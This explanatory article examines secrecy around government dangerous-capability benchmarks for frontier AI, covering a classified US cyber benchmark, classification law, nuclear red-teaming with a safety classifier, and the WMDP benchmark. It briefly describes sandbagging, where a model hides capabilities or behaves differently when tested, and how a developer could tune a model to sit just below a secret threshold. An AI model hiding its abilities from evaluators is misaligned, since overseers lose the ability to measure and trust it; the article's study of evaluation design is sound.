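# Classified national-security benchmarks for frontier AI models: the case for secrecy and its limits

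## What can be kept secret about an AI safety test

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. Governments now test them for dangerous abilities, often before release, and keep part of that testing secret. In the United States, Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), classified the test of hacking ability used to decide which models get special handling. The government finished the rules for applying that test in August 2026 but did not publish them, although the order does not classify them. People dispute whether the reasons for keeping the test secret also apply to the rules.

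A "secret test" can mean that outsiders never see the questions, that they see the questions but not the score, or that they know the score but not what follows from it.

### From prompt to score

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do serious harm or help someone do it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists the usual subjects: hacking; chemical, biological and nuclear knowledge; psychological manipulation; AI research; and autonomy that could let a system escape human control. Developers run these tests on their own models and also bring in outsiders. According to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), outsiders' results can give governments and the public more confidence in a model and help companies improve their safeguards.

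In an invented, harmless example of such a test, evaluators build a website for a fictional bakery on a computer with no internet connection. One page requires the baker's password and contains the phrase "blue teapot 41". The evaluators also leave an old backup file containing the password in a folder that anyone can read, as a careless owner might. They tell the model in the prompt that it has a command line and thirty minutes, that the site is a practice target, and that it should report the phrase on the locked page. The model lists the folders, finds the password in the backup, logs in and submits the phrase. A short program records a 1 if the answer matches the stored phrase and a 0 otherwise.

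A model can give different answers to the same prompt, so the evaluators run the task ten times, and the model succeeds in seven. They also run thirty-nine other tasks ten times each, some of them much harder. In total, the model succeeds in 248 of 400 attempts, or 62 per cent. The forty tasks and the scoring rule together make up a benchmark. If the evaluators decided beforehand that any model scoring 60 per cent or more needs special handling, this model needs it.

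The bakery task is an agentic evaluation, in which the model takes several steps using tools instead of just answering a question. NAAIMES (2026), a network of government AI testers, distinguishes this kind of test from red-team testing, in which people or programs attack an AI system to find its vulnerabilities. The two kinds of test produce different secrets. A red-team report may describe working ways around the safeguards of a product that millions of people use, whereas the bakery score describes only what the model managed to do.

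Five public bodies come up repeatedly in this field:

- The National Security Agency (NSA) is the US agency that intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own secret systems.
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, helps defend civilian federal networks and critical infrastructure such as hospitals and utilities.
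- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the Commerce Department's body for measurement and technical standards.
- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of NIST, tests AI models under voluntary agreements with their developers; in autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), "super intelligence" being the administration's new term for AI.
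- The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is the British government's evaluator of advanced AI.

### Five layers of a test

**Test items.** In the example, these are the forty tasks: the fake websites, the prompts, the planted passwords and the stored answers. Anyone who has them can train a model to pass. Accidentally including them in training data, which researchers call contamination, has much the same effect. Some items can also teach readers something dangerous. The bakery example doesn't, but a question about weapons might. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, gives examples of what it calls information hazards: detailed information on acquiring such weapons, on carrying out critical parts of an attack, or on specific pathogens where the facts are not widely known.

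**Method and scoring.** This layer covers everything that turns the test items into a score: the tools, the time limit, the number of tries, the model version and the counting rule. The counting rule alone can change a score substantially. A model with a one-in-ten chance of success on each try would score about 10 per cent if it had one try per task. If a task counted as passed when at least one of ten tries succeeded, the same model would score about 65 per cent, since 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65.

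The version of the model matters as much. An evaluator who can reach only the commercial product is testing its guardrails along with its abilities, and Charnock and colleagues warn that the guardrails can hide how capable the model really is. CAISI often gets around this, because developers frequently supply it with models whose safeguards they have reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. A reader who does not know which version the evaluators tested cannot tell what a low score means. (Even a well-run test has limits here: *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cautions that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability.)

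Some parts of a test's method are riskier to reveal than others. Publishing the rule that a matching phrase earns one point carries little risk. Publishing a technique for drawing more dangerous abilities out of a model carries more, and the Singapore document identifies such techniques as potentially sensitive to share. The distinction is workable enough that *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to describe how they constructed, graded and scored a test, while recognising that some details pose a security risk.

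The **threshold** in this example is the 60 per cent line. Knowing it would hardly help a criminal break into anything, but a developer could use it to steer a model to a score of 59 per cent. If the line is secret, however, developers cannot plan for what happens above it, and outsiders cannot notice if somebody quietly moves it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) makes the second point about the safety policies that AI companies publish, arguing that an explicit limit on acceptable risk gives outsiders a reference point for seeing when a company weakens its standards.

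**Results.** A result describes one model's performance, such as 62 per cent overall or seven out of ten on the bakery. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes a range of disclosure, from complete silence, even about whether a review happened, to a detailed report. Between these, an evaluator can confirm that the review took place and name the developer, the purpose and the dates. That gives some assurance and exposes little, but readers can't judge whether the developer fixed what the evaluator found. A standard rating would let them compare models if the tests were similar enough. A more detailed report is more useful to the developer's customers, but also to a thief deciding which model to steal.

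The **review framework** sets out who submits a model, when, to whom and under what protections, and what follows from the result. For the invented benchmark, it might require every developer to send its new flagship model to a government laboratory three weeks before release. If the model reached the threshold, security teams at banks and hospitals would get it a month before everyone else. Publishing these rules would not reveal the backup file, the counting rule or the 62 per cent. The framework could still contain details worth hiding, such as where the laboratory stores unreleased models and who has the keys.

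Each layer can be kept secret separately, but publishing some layers can reveal others. Suppose the evaluators keep the threshold secret but publish every model's score and a list of the models that received special handling. If a model that scored 62 per cent is on the list and one that scored 58 is not, readers can infer that the threshold is roughly between those scores.

### Classified, restricted, held-out, unpublished

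Something can be out of public view for quite different reasons, and the reason determines who may still see it.

The Information Security Oversight Office's *Classified National Security Information* (2009), the text of Executive Order 13526, sets four legal conditions for classifying information. An official with the authority to classify must make the decision. The information must be owned or controlled by the US government, or produced by or for it. It must fall into a listed category, such as the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems relating to national security. The official must also reasonably expect disclosure to damage national security, and be able to describe the damage. Information is Confidential if the expected harm is "damage", Secret if it is "serious damage", and Top Secret if it is "exceptionally grave damage".

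To read classified material, a person needs a clearance (an official finding of eligibility), a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know. An NSA analyst with a clearance still has no right to open a classified test unrelated to their work. Information is not classified just because it is dangerous. If a company writes a hacking test for its own use, the test is a trade secret, however dangerous its contents, unless the government comes to own or control it.

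The same order requires officials to mark which portions of a document are classified and, where the secret part is small, to put it in a separate addendum whenever practicable. That favours treating each of the five layers separately. But officials may also classify a compilation of individually harmless facts if together they reveal something that none of them reveals alone, as the scores and the list do in the threshold example.

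Controlled Unclassified Information, or CUI, is the official term for information that is restricted but not classified. *Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)* (2016), the governing rule in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, covers information that the government creates or possesses and that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits an agency to protect. An agency may not impose its own controls on unclassified material without such a basis. Nobody needs a clearance for CUI, and agencies may share it with people outside government, including a company's engineers, if this serves a lawful government purpose and no other restriction prevents it.

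A held-out test has no particular legal status. Its makers keep the items from developers and the public so that nobody can train a model on them. NIST's AI Technology Evaluation programme is an example. According to Defense One (2026), it gives models "blind" data to process, at first in image-analysis tasks drawn from quantum science, genomics and public safety, and applies common metrics and scoring. The people who maintain a held-out test can see its items without a clearance, unless the test is also classified.

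The remaining category is unclassified information that the government holds but has not released. Some of it is CUI. The rest carries no protective label and is "uncontrolled unclassified information" under the regulation. The agency chooses whom to show it to, though anyone may request it under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which requires agencies to release records unless an exemption applies. Test results can fall into this category. In August 2026 members of Congress began asking why CAISI had stopped publishing its reports on how safely certain AI systems performed, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026).

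For a reader who wants access, unpublished is often the least restrictive of these conditions, but it is also the least regulated in one respect. A classified document must identify the official who classified it, give a concise reason and include instructions for its eventual declassification. An agency that simply does not post a document does not have to provide any of this.

### Four audiences

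Most defenders of classification want to keep test details from foreign states and criminals, who could learn from hazardous test items, copy the techniques that draw out a model's dangerous abilities, or use the results to pick a target.

Evaluators may also want to keep test items and thresholds secret from the developer, so that it cannot train its model for the test. But the developer is also best placed to fix any problems the test finds. Under Executive Order 14409, officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company may or may not learn how the government rated its model, as Breaking Defense (2026) pointed out.

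The model itself may have absorbed the answers in training. It may also behave differently when something in its surroundings indicates that it is being tested. Stelling and colleagues list among the special difficulties of AI risk that a system might conceal dangerous capabilities, a behaviour researchers call sandbagging. An evaluator worried about this would want to keep the model from recognising the bakery as a test, and would have to drop the line in the prompt about a practice target.

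The public, which includes customers, journalists, independent researchers and voters, often loses access as a side effect of secrecy aimed at others. A foreign intelligence service can read anything the public can, and text on the open web tends to end up in training data.

Who can see a secret test depends on why it is secret. If the evaluators' only worry is that the bakery task will end up in a future model's training data, they cannot post it online, but they can let a legislator or a judge read a printed copy, including the planted password, in a closed room. As long as the text stays in that room, the next model's score will be just as trustworthy. They can also publish the counting rule, the threshold and the 62 per cent figure immediately. If they were worried about a foreign intelligence service instead, they would have to limit access to people with security clearances, including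 the developer's own cleared engineers.

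## Executive Order 14409 and the reasons for a classified cyber benchmark

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic unveiled Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding flaws in software. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, it found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws that a program's makers do not know about and so have not fixed) in major operating systems and web browsers. The Next Web (2026) reported that one of them, a bug in the operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old. Defense One (2026) explained that Anthropic withheld the model from the public because attackers could have misused the same ability. Anthropic gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could secure important software.

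US intelligence agencies also tested Mythos, in an exercise that Anthropic ran with them. An unnamed official told the Associated Press that the model had found vulnerabilities in highly sensitive government computer systems within hours. Senator Mark Warner had made a stronger claim at a Senate hearing on 11 June, when he said that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours and attributed this to General Joshua Rudd, who heads the NSA. In the official's account, Mythos found flaws but had not necessarily exploited them in that time. The NSA declined to comment. Both accounts became public after President Trump had signed the order, so it is hard to know how much the exercise influenced it, although Tom's Hardware considered it clear that Mythos and similar models had prompted the order.

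Trump had first planned to sign the order on 21 May. The White House called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some invited executives were already on their way to Washington, according to Lawfare. CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security* reported that Trump told the press he disliked parts of the text and worried about harming American companies competing with China. Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, which printed the full draft, added that his adviser David Sacks had reportedly warned him that a voluntary review might later become mandatory.

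The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model. The order Trump signed on 2 June cut this to 30, and some in the industry had wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR. The passage ordering a classified test is identical in both versions. The reported objections concerned delay and government control over releases, and do not seem to have included secrecy.

### What Section 3 orders

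Section 3(a) of the order, the first of Section 3's three parts as printed in the Federal Register, gives the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to "develop and maintain a classified benchmarking process" for the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. It also calls for a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model", and leaves "such a determination" to the director of the NSA, who must consult several other officials.

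That phrase could refer to setting the threshold or to deciding whether a particular model has reached it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reads it as covering both, and objects that the same official then writes the standard and applies it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the order gives no technical definition of a covered frontier model.

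Many reports, including Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) and RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, describe the threshold as classified. They may be right about what the government has done, but the order's wording does not settle whether the threshold is classified. The order applies the word "classified" to the benchmarking process, then adds "and determine the threshold". That phrase may give officials a second task, separate from building the classified process, or it may state one of the purposes of the process, in which case the threshold comes out of classified work. Neither reading makes the threshold itself secret, since a classified process can have a public outcome. The National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* follows the text more closely when it describes a threshold to be determined "through a classified benchmarking process",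 though it also calls the designation itself classified.

An official may well have classified the threshold separately, and would be obviously tempted to if it is a score on a secret test. But the official must then be able to describe the damage from disclosure, and the damage from revealing a number differs from the damage from revealing the tasks.

It is also unclear how much of the test AI companies can see. The assessments that officials may share with them could contain only scores or full accounts of what a model did. The White House fact sheet issued with the order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, describes a process "against which industry may assess their models". If companies run the test themselves, at least some of their cleared staff will need access to it. The secrecy would then be aimed mainly at foreign states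 and criminals, and companies would have partial access.

Section 3(b) orders a voluntary framework through which developers can ask whether a model qualifies, give the government early access to it, and help choose the trusted partners who get access next. The section mentions confidentiality and nondisclosure as conditions on the government's access to a company's unreleased model, but it does not use the word "classified". The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026).

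The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to "other trusted partners". The Associated Press instead described a review lasting up to a month before public release, and other outlets used similar wording. If a company planned to give a new model to a group of banks and hospitals on 31 May, the government could have it from 1 May. The public might get the model in July, or never, and the order sets no length for the stage between partner release and public release. The Congressional Research Service and RUSI both describe the sequence correctly, as The Washington Times (2026) had for the 90 days in the draft.

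Under Section 3(c), none of this may be read as authority for a mandatory licence or permit. Fortune (2026) reported that on the day of the signing the White House also denied that it was overseeing all new models, and said such oversight would chill free speech and innovation. A company whose model reaches the threshold may still release it without the government's permission, at least under this order.

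### Two hundred tasks as training material

Neither the order nor the fact sheet explains why the process has to be classified. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* plausibly suggests that publishing detailed tests of offensive hacking could help malicious actors evaluate or improve their own systems.

Suppose a hostile state steals a set of 200 hacking tasks, along with the practice computers and the program that scores each attempt 1 or 0. The state's own AI model solves 40 tasks almost every time, 60 about once in twenty attempts, and the other 100 never. The state's engineers run the model on each task fifty times.

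They learn little from the 40 easy tasks, where nearly every attempt scores 1, or from the 100 hard ones, where every attempt scores 0, because there is little or no difference between attempts to compare. The other 60 tasks are more useful. They produce 3,000 attempts, of which about 150 succeed, and each task has a 92 per cent chance of yielding at least one success (1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92). In reinforcement learning, a common training method, the engineers adjust the model to make it more likely to act as it did in the successful attempts and less likely to act as it did in the failures. They don't need an expert to write out solutions, because they can tell from the scores which attempts worked. After a few rounds, the model may solve most of the 60 tasks and begin to solve a few of the 100 hard ones, which gives the engineers new successes to train on.

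A model trained on all 200 tasks might have memorised them without becoming any better at hacking in general. Careful engineers would therefore train it on 150 and hold back the other 50. If its score on those 50 also rises, it has probably learned something it can use on other tasks.

Even a state that never trains on the stolen set could use it to pick the most dangerous version of a model. Developers make many versions and have to choose between them, and a large, well-made test with automatic marking is good for this. Suppose one version would solve 40 per cent of tasks like these in the long run and another would solve 30 per cent. If each version attempts all 200 tasks once, the better one will score higher about 98 times in 100. With only 20 tasks, it would do so about 70 times in 100.

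How useful a leak would be depends on what leaks. The prompts alone would be much less useful, because someone would have to rebuild the practice computers and write a new marking program. A published score would not help the engineers train or choose anything.

The obvious objection is that such material is already public. In late June the testing company Irregular released a benchmark on which models try to run code on someone else's machine, gain higher privileges and reach a restricted network, according to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026), and the companies Wiz and Vals AI have been developing similar ones. A state that can train an advanced AI model can also employ skilled hackers, and they can write 200 tasks. There may be groups with the computing power to train a model and nobody who knows how to break into a computer, but they must be rare. (A criminal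 gang adapting a freely downloadable model might come close.)

Experience with the public tests supports both sides. David Slater, a co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios that its AI agents, given extra training and human expertise, had surpassed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. This is a company's claim about its own product, and Slater did not say that Armadin had trained on the benchmark tasks. If the claim is roughly true, a small company quickly surpassed the public tests without access to a classified one.

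But Slater also called the public benchmarks "totally saturated" and "useless", and this is a valid argument for secrecy. When a model solves every task in a set, every attempt scores 1, as with the 40 easy tasks in the example, and its makers can no longer use the set to improve the model or to choose between versions. A classified set that is still hard for the best models would help them do both.

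It is difficult to say how long that advantage would last. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, quoted by Axios, warned that tests meant to be challenging for years "are saturated in months". Outside companies keep writing harder tests, and the NSA will have to do the same to keep its own useful. Stealing a well-made but generic classified set would therefore probably save a state with competent hackers some months of work. That saving would matter, especially in a field that moves this fast, but it would be a much smaller harm than giving the state an ability it could not otherwise acquire.

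### Tasks built on real systems

The case for secrecy is far stronger if the tasks contain facts that an adversary's experts do not already know.

One of the 200 tasks might ask a model to break into a copy of a mail server used by several government departments. The copy might contain a flaw that the server's manufacturer has not yet discovered. Anyone who read the task and its stored solution could immediately use the flaw against the real servers, without training a model. A second task might reproduce the layout of a military network, including the one old machine that connects two parts of it. A third might copy the way the NSA enters foreign systems, including the order of the steps and the traces that its operators erase. A foreign security service could use that task to search its own logs for signs of NSA intrusions.

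Merve Hickok, who heads the Center for AI and Digital Policy, says classification has the benefit of stopping adversaries from working out which exploits (working methods of using a flaw) the government "can and can't detect" (Hickok, 2026). She makes the point in passing in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, an article that is otherwise very critical of the secrecy.

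It is not publicly known whether the benchmark contains any such tasks, but there are reasons to think it might. Defense One reported, citing current and former officials, that the NSA uses Mythos to test the defences of US military networks and to see how well it can find weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. An agency doing that work has realistic material to draw on. Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic’s Glasswing initiative raises questions for US cyber operations* (2026) noted that offensive operations depend on understanding a target's defences. A task that accurately represents such a target would therefore show how much the agency knows about it.

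Better tests may also need more of this material. Slater complained that current benchmarks measure only "the most bare bones fundamentals" and wanted future ones to resemble real production systems. A test made of puzzles that any competent computer security teacher could write is safe to publish, but it is a poor measure of what a model could do to a power company. Tasks that follow real networks more closely predict real harm better, but a thief could also learn more from them.

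The usual objection, that a capable state can write its own tasks, is much weaker here. Chinese experts can write a difficult exercise about a mail server, but they can't include an American department's actual settings or a previously unknown flaw unless they have already obtained or found them. They may have done so, since states constantly look for such flaws. According to the Associated Press, more than 100 cybersecurity experts and industry leaders told the administration in June that Anthropic's Mythos models were "not uniquely good" at finding them.

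Secrets of this kind also stop being sensitive at different rates. Once the manufacturer has repaired the mail server and its customers have installed the repair, the flaw is harmless and the task built on it could in principle be published. The same executive order sets up a clearinghouse to find software flaws and distribute repairs. An evaluator who kept a serious flaw secret to preserve a test question would be working against the clearinghouse and would leave every other user of the server exposed. The layout of a network stays sensitive until the network is rebuilt, and a technique that the NSA still uses may stay sensitive for many years.

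Evaluators can reduce the danger beforehand by building a fictional network with the same kinds of weakness as a real one, or by using flaws that manufacturers have already repaired and that the model is unlikely to have seen in training. Such a test might be slightly less realistic, but a leak would do much less damage. Collecting everything in one place is also risky. The Congressional Research Service warned that federal systems holding sensitive model details and data on cyber threats could become targets.

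### Knowing the threshold

An adversary might also want to know the threshold, because it shows how capable a model can become before it draws attention. Suppose a model becomes a covered frontier model when it solves 120 of the 200 tasks. A developer that knew both the tasks and the threshold could keep its model at 118 and avoid the designation.

It is hard to see which adversary would bother to keep its models below the American threshold. A Chinese company has no need to, since the order does not require it to submit its models to the NSA. An American company that wants to avoid the review can decline to take part.

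An American company may still have a reason to aim for 118. Campus Technology points out that the government has considerable leverage over developers through contracts, research funding and export controls, so openly refusing a voluntary review could hurt the company. Scoring just below the threshold would look better than refusing. Keeping the tasks from developers largely addresses this worry, because a developer that knows the threshold is 120 but has never seen the tasks can only estimate its model's score from its own tests. Keeping the number from banks, hospitals and members of Congress adds nothing to that protection.

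A foreign intelligence service could learn almost nothing from a threshold such as "120 out of 200" if it had never seen the test. The threshold would be a real concern if the service also had the tasks, because the NSA might set it at the point where it expects a model to defeat the defences of a typical government network. The service could then infer something about the quality of those defences.

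Secrecy also has drawbacks. The law firm Ropes & Gray advised its clients that, because the criteria are classified, developers may not know in advance whether a model will qualify. Hickok adds that smaller companies, academics and journalists cannot tell how officials set the threshold or whether they apply it consistently.

The government could avoid most of this by describing the threshold in words. It could announce that it designates models able to break into a well-defended company network without human help, and keep the corresponding score secret. Rosen and O'Brien, in *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, noted on the day of the signing that the order doesn't specify the factors behind the threshold or how much of them will be public. Nothing in the order's text prevents such an announcement.

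### What the secrecy protects

Defenders of classification can argue that secrecy is worthwhile even if it only delays an adversary. If the NSA knows what the newest models can do while rivals are less sure, even for a few months, the government could use that time to repair its own networks or break into other people's. A writer for Semafor made a version of this argument in August, saying that the practical purpose of the review is to give the government a head start, which could be valuable in both attack and defence and which it would want to keep private anyway. Secrecy is also easier to reverse than publication, because officials can release a task later if it proves harmless but cannot recall a dangerous one once it is online.

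The argument is reasonable, but it justifies secrecy about what the government has learned and how it learned it. It doesn't obviously justify secrecy about every rule the government uses to decide which models to examine. The same article also partly supports the critics, because its author doubts that the government has much to hide yet and thinks the private sector knows far more about AI safety. If so, people in companies already know much of what an adversary might hope to find in the classified test, and it may be easier to steal from those companies.

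Both Hickok and the Semafor writer compare the secret benchmark unfavourably with the tests for new drugs and cars. The comparison is a better argument for publishing the benchmark's rules than for publishing its tasks. A car designed to do well in a published crash test will usually be safer, but training a model to do well in a published hacking test will make it more capable of hacking.

The same 200 tasks could also help defenders. A security company could use them to train a model that finds weaknesses in a hospital's network before criminals do, and the order asks CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get such tools. Most of these defenders lack clearances, so they could not use classified tasks. For generic tasks, which a hostile state could write for itself, secrecy might hurt defenders more than it hurts the state. Whether secrecy does more good than harm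 depends on how good the tasks are and how quickly each side could replace them, and nobody outside the government can check either.

The argument from adversaries is strongest for keeping unrepaired flaws, details of real networks and the NSA's own techniques secret. Full classification seems justified for these, since one careless reader could do damage that rewriting the test would not undo. The argument is moderately strong for hard, original tasks and their practice computers and marking programs, as long as public tests remain easier. For a model's results, it depends on how detailed they are. A record of each step a model took to break into a network could serve as instructions, but a total score could not. UK AISI, for example, publishes cyber results without releasing everything it used to obtain them.

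The argument for secrecy is weakest for the threshold, if it is published without the tasks, and for procedural facts, such as how many attempts a model gets and whether it must exploit a flaw or only find it to succeed. The two accounts of the Mythos exercise differ on this last point. Disclosing which standard the NSA uses would make its designations much easier to understand without helping anyone break into a system.

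## Nuclear, biological and chemical tests: when the questions themselves are dangerous

The questions and answers in a test about nuclear, biological or chemical weapons may contain facts that a would-be weapon maker lacks. Such a test could therefore be useful to anyone who reads it, whereas a stolen hacking test is useful mainly to someone with an AI model to train or a network to attack. This information hazard is the strongest argument for keeping test items secret.

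Suppose, as a harmless example, that a pottery workshop makes a blue glaze nobody else has managed to copy, and a rival gets hold of the quiz it gives its apprentices. In one question, the glaze has come out grey and the apprentice must choose the cause: the kiln was too hot, the kiln cooled too quickly or the clay was damp. Even without the answer key, the rival learns that grey is a common failure and has three causes to try, and the key narrows them to one. Three hundred questions like this would amount to a manual, even if none contained the recipe.

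An expert's answer key shows which advice is right. Old pottery books may contain all of this, as the rival might object, but they also contain a great deal of bad advice.

An adversary with its own experts gains little from such an answer key. That objection weakened the case for hiding generic hacking tasks, but it has less force here because evaluators also worry about small groups and about governments that have no weapons experts. The damage from a leak is also harder to undo, because a software company can fix the flaw that a hacking task exploits, but no one can change the facts about physics or a virus.

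### Secret from the moment of writing

US law already determines much of what an evaluator must keep secret about nuclear weapons. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 kept the Manhattan Project's rigid wartime controls on information, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Security Classification of Information*. The Act called the protected information Restricted Data. The current definition, in the eCFR, covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy, except data the government has declassified or moved to another category.

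People often describe Restricted Data as "born secret". Under Executive Order 13526, information is unclassified until an official decides otherwise, but new information that fits the definition of Restricted Data is presumed classified until the director of the Energy Department's Office of Classification has ruled on it. The rules apply to private people who generate such information as well as to officials. They also forbid automatic declassification, so a secret test question does not become public after a set number of years. The Energy Department has authority over Restricted Data across the whole government, as the Federal Register's *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018) explains, so even the NSA could not release such a question on its own.

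These rules largely determine who can run a serious nuclear test. To find out whether a model could help someone design a weapon, an evaluator has to ask about things that weapon designers know, and know the right answers. The answer key is likely to be Restricted Data, which only cleared people may write. Graders need clearance too, because without it they could not tell a correct answer from a plausible wrong one, and a cleared colleague could not explain the difference without revealing the secret. If the model answers correctly, the transcript may also contain Restricted Data, even if the company trained the model only on public text.

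The computers used for classified tests need authorisation, as do the staff. In June 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, announced a cloud service for Secret Restricted Data, built with Amazon Web Services (NNSA, 2026). It was the first cloud with agency-wide authorisation for such data, according to FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission*. The agency plans to use it for scientific work and did not present it as a place to test AI models. But the largest models need a lot of hardware, and finding enough in a cleared facility must be one of the practical difficulties of testing them.

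However, the law is so broad that a nuclear question's classification is weak evidence that publishing it would help anyone build a weapon. Officials must be able to describe the expected harm when they mark something Secret or Top Secret, but the information is already presumed secret because of its subject. The information-hazard argument therefore needs separate evidence of danger, which is easy to provide for questions about weapon design but may not be for a question that barely falls within the legal definition.

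### What left the classified room

The NNSA began assessing Anthropic's Claude models for nuclear risks in April 2024. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported the work that November, a month after President Biden issued a memorandum calling on the Energy Department and other agencies to run AI safety tests in classified settings. According to Firstpost, the project was to continue until February and include an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

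NNSA staff spent about a year red-teaming Claude in a secure environment to find out whether it would give people dangerous help with nuclear weapons. Anthropic's account of the exercise omits the questions, Claude's answers and any score, so readers cannot tell from it whether Claude could produce anything alarming.

The NNSA used its staff's findings to write a list of nuclear risk indicators, signs that separate a worrying conversation about weapons from an ordinary one about energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that let it share the indicators with Anthropic. A company can use them to recognize a suspicious conversation without holding the answers to the questions in it.

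Anthropic turned the list into a classifier, a second AI system that labels conversations with Claude as harmful or benign. The company needed examples to test it, but the NNSA could not share classified information and Anthropic could not share its users' private conversations. Anthropic instead generated hundreds of synthetic prompts (more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*) from examples that the NNSA supplied. It ran the classifier on them and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked the labels. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier and repeated the process.

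In the published test, the classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the benign ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2 per cent. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported the announcement on 21 August 2025. By then, Anthropic was already running the classifier on some real conversations.

If every mistake was a missed harmful prompt, Anthropic's three figures imply that about 73 per cent of the test prompts were harmful. In that case, the 3.8 per cent of all prompts that the classifier got wrong must equal 5.2 per cent of the harmful ones (3.8 ÷ 5.2 ≈ 0.73). In a set of 300, that leaves about 80 benign prompts. Getting all 80 right is encouraging, but a classifier that wrongly flags 3 per cent of benign prompts would still have about a 9 per cent chance of doing so (0.97⁸⁰ ≈ 0.09).

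Hardly anyone who talks to Claude about nuclear subjects is building a bomb, so even a low error rate can produce more false alarms than real catches. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 such conversations is harmful and that the classifier wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. Out of 100,000 conversations, it would catch about 95 of the 100 harmful ones and flag 999 innocent ones, roughly ten false alarms for each real catch. Anthropic met this problem on a smaller scale when events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news. The classifier flagged people who were only discussing the news, and a second system that reviews several flagged conversations together had to correct it. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own red-teamers, who did not know it was running. That is a fairer test than the synthetic one, although Anthropic gives no numbers for it.

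The invented prompts and the indicators also came from the NNSA. If the agency overlooked some way of asking for help with a weapon, the classifier probably misses it and the test probably leaves it out. An outsider who thinks of a new way has no list to check it against.

The work was still useful even though the questions were secret. Anthropic said it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other developers could build similar classifiers with the NNSA. But the arrangement depends on the government's goodwill. *Trump bans AI firm Anthropic from federal agencies* (Majumdar and Camino Gonzalez, 2026) reported that President Trump ordered federal agencies in February 2026 to phase out Anthropic's technology after a dispute over military use. An NNSA spokesperson told the Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 9* that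 the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with the company and its uses of the technology. A developer that loses the NNSA as a partner cannot simply hire another laboratory, because any replacement would need the government's permission to hold the data.

### WMDP: questions next to the danger

American law does not treat biological or chemical knowledge as secret from the moment it is created. Export controls restrict some of it, but private researchers can write tests and mostly have to judge for themselves what is too dangerous to publish.

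Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, tried to measure dangerous knowledge without publishing any. As first released, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) had 4,157 four-option multiple-choice questions: 1,520 on biology, 2,225 on hacking and 412 on chemistry. The questions cost more than $200,000 to write. They test knowledge that comes before the dangerous knowledge, is closely related to it or forms one component of it. The idea is that a model that doesn't know the surrounding field is unlikely to know its most dangerous part.

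To keep hazards out, the team immediately removed any question that subject experts flagged as sensitive. Two more experts then checked each biology and chemistry question for sensitive material, and lawyers advised on whether publication complied with export controls.

The team published its test because, it argued, developers' private tests kept other scientists from studying the problem and covered only a few specific routes to harm. It also wanted to encourage research on unlearning, in which engineers train a model to lose a chosen body of knowledge, because researchers cannot compare unlearning methods without a shared test. Yi-34B, one of the models in the study, answered 76.3 per cent of the biology questions correctly before the team applied its own unlearning method and 30.9 per cent afterwards. Guessing would give 25 per cent.

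A stand-in test may not track the real thing, so Li and colleagues checked theirs against 122 biology questions that they had removed as too sensitive and kept private. Yi-34B and a smaller model, Zephyr-7B, scored about as well on the private questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. Outsiders learned that the stand-in worked without seeing any of the private questions.

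The check used only two models from the same period and 122 questions, few enough that chance alone can move a score by about eight points either way. It also cannot show that scores on the public and sensitive questions will continue to match. A model trained on every virology textbook might get nearly all the public questions right and still fail the sensitive ones, and its public score would not reveal this.

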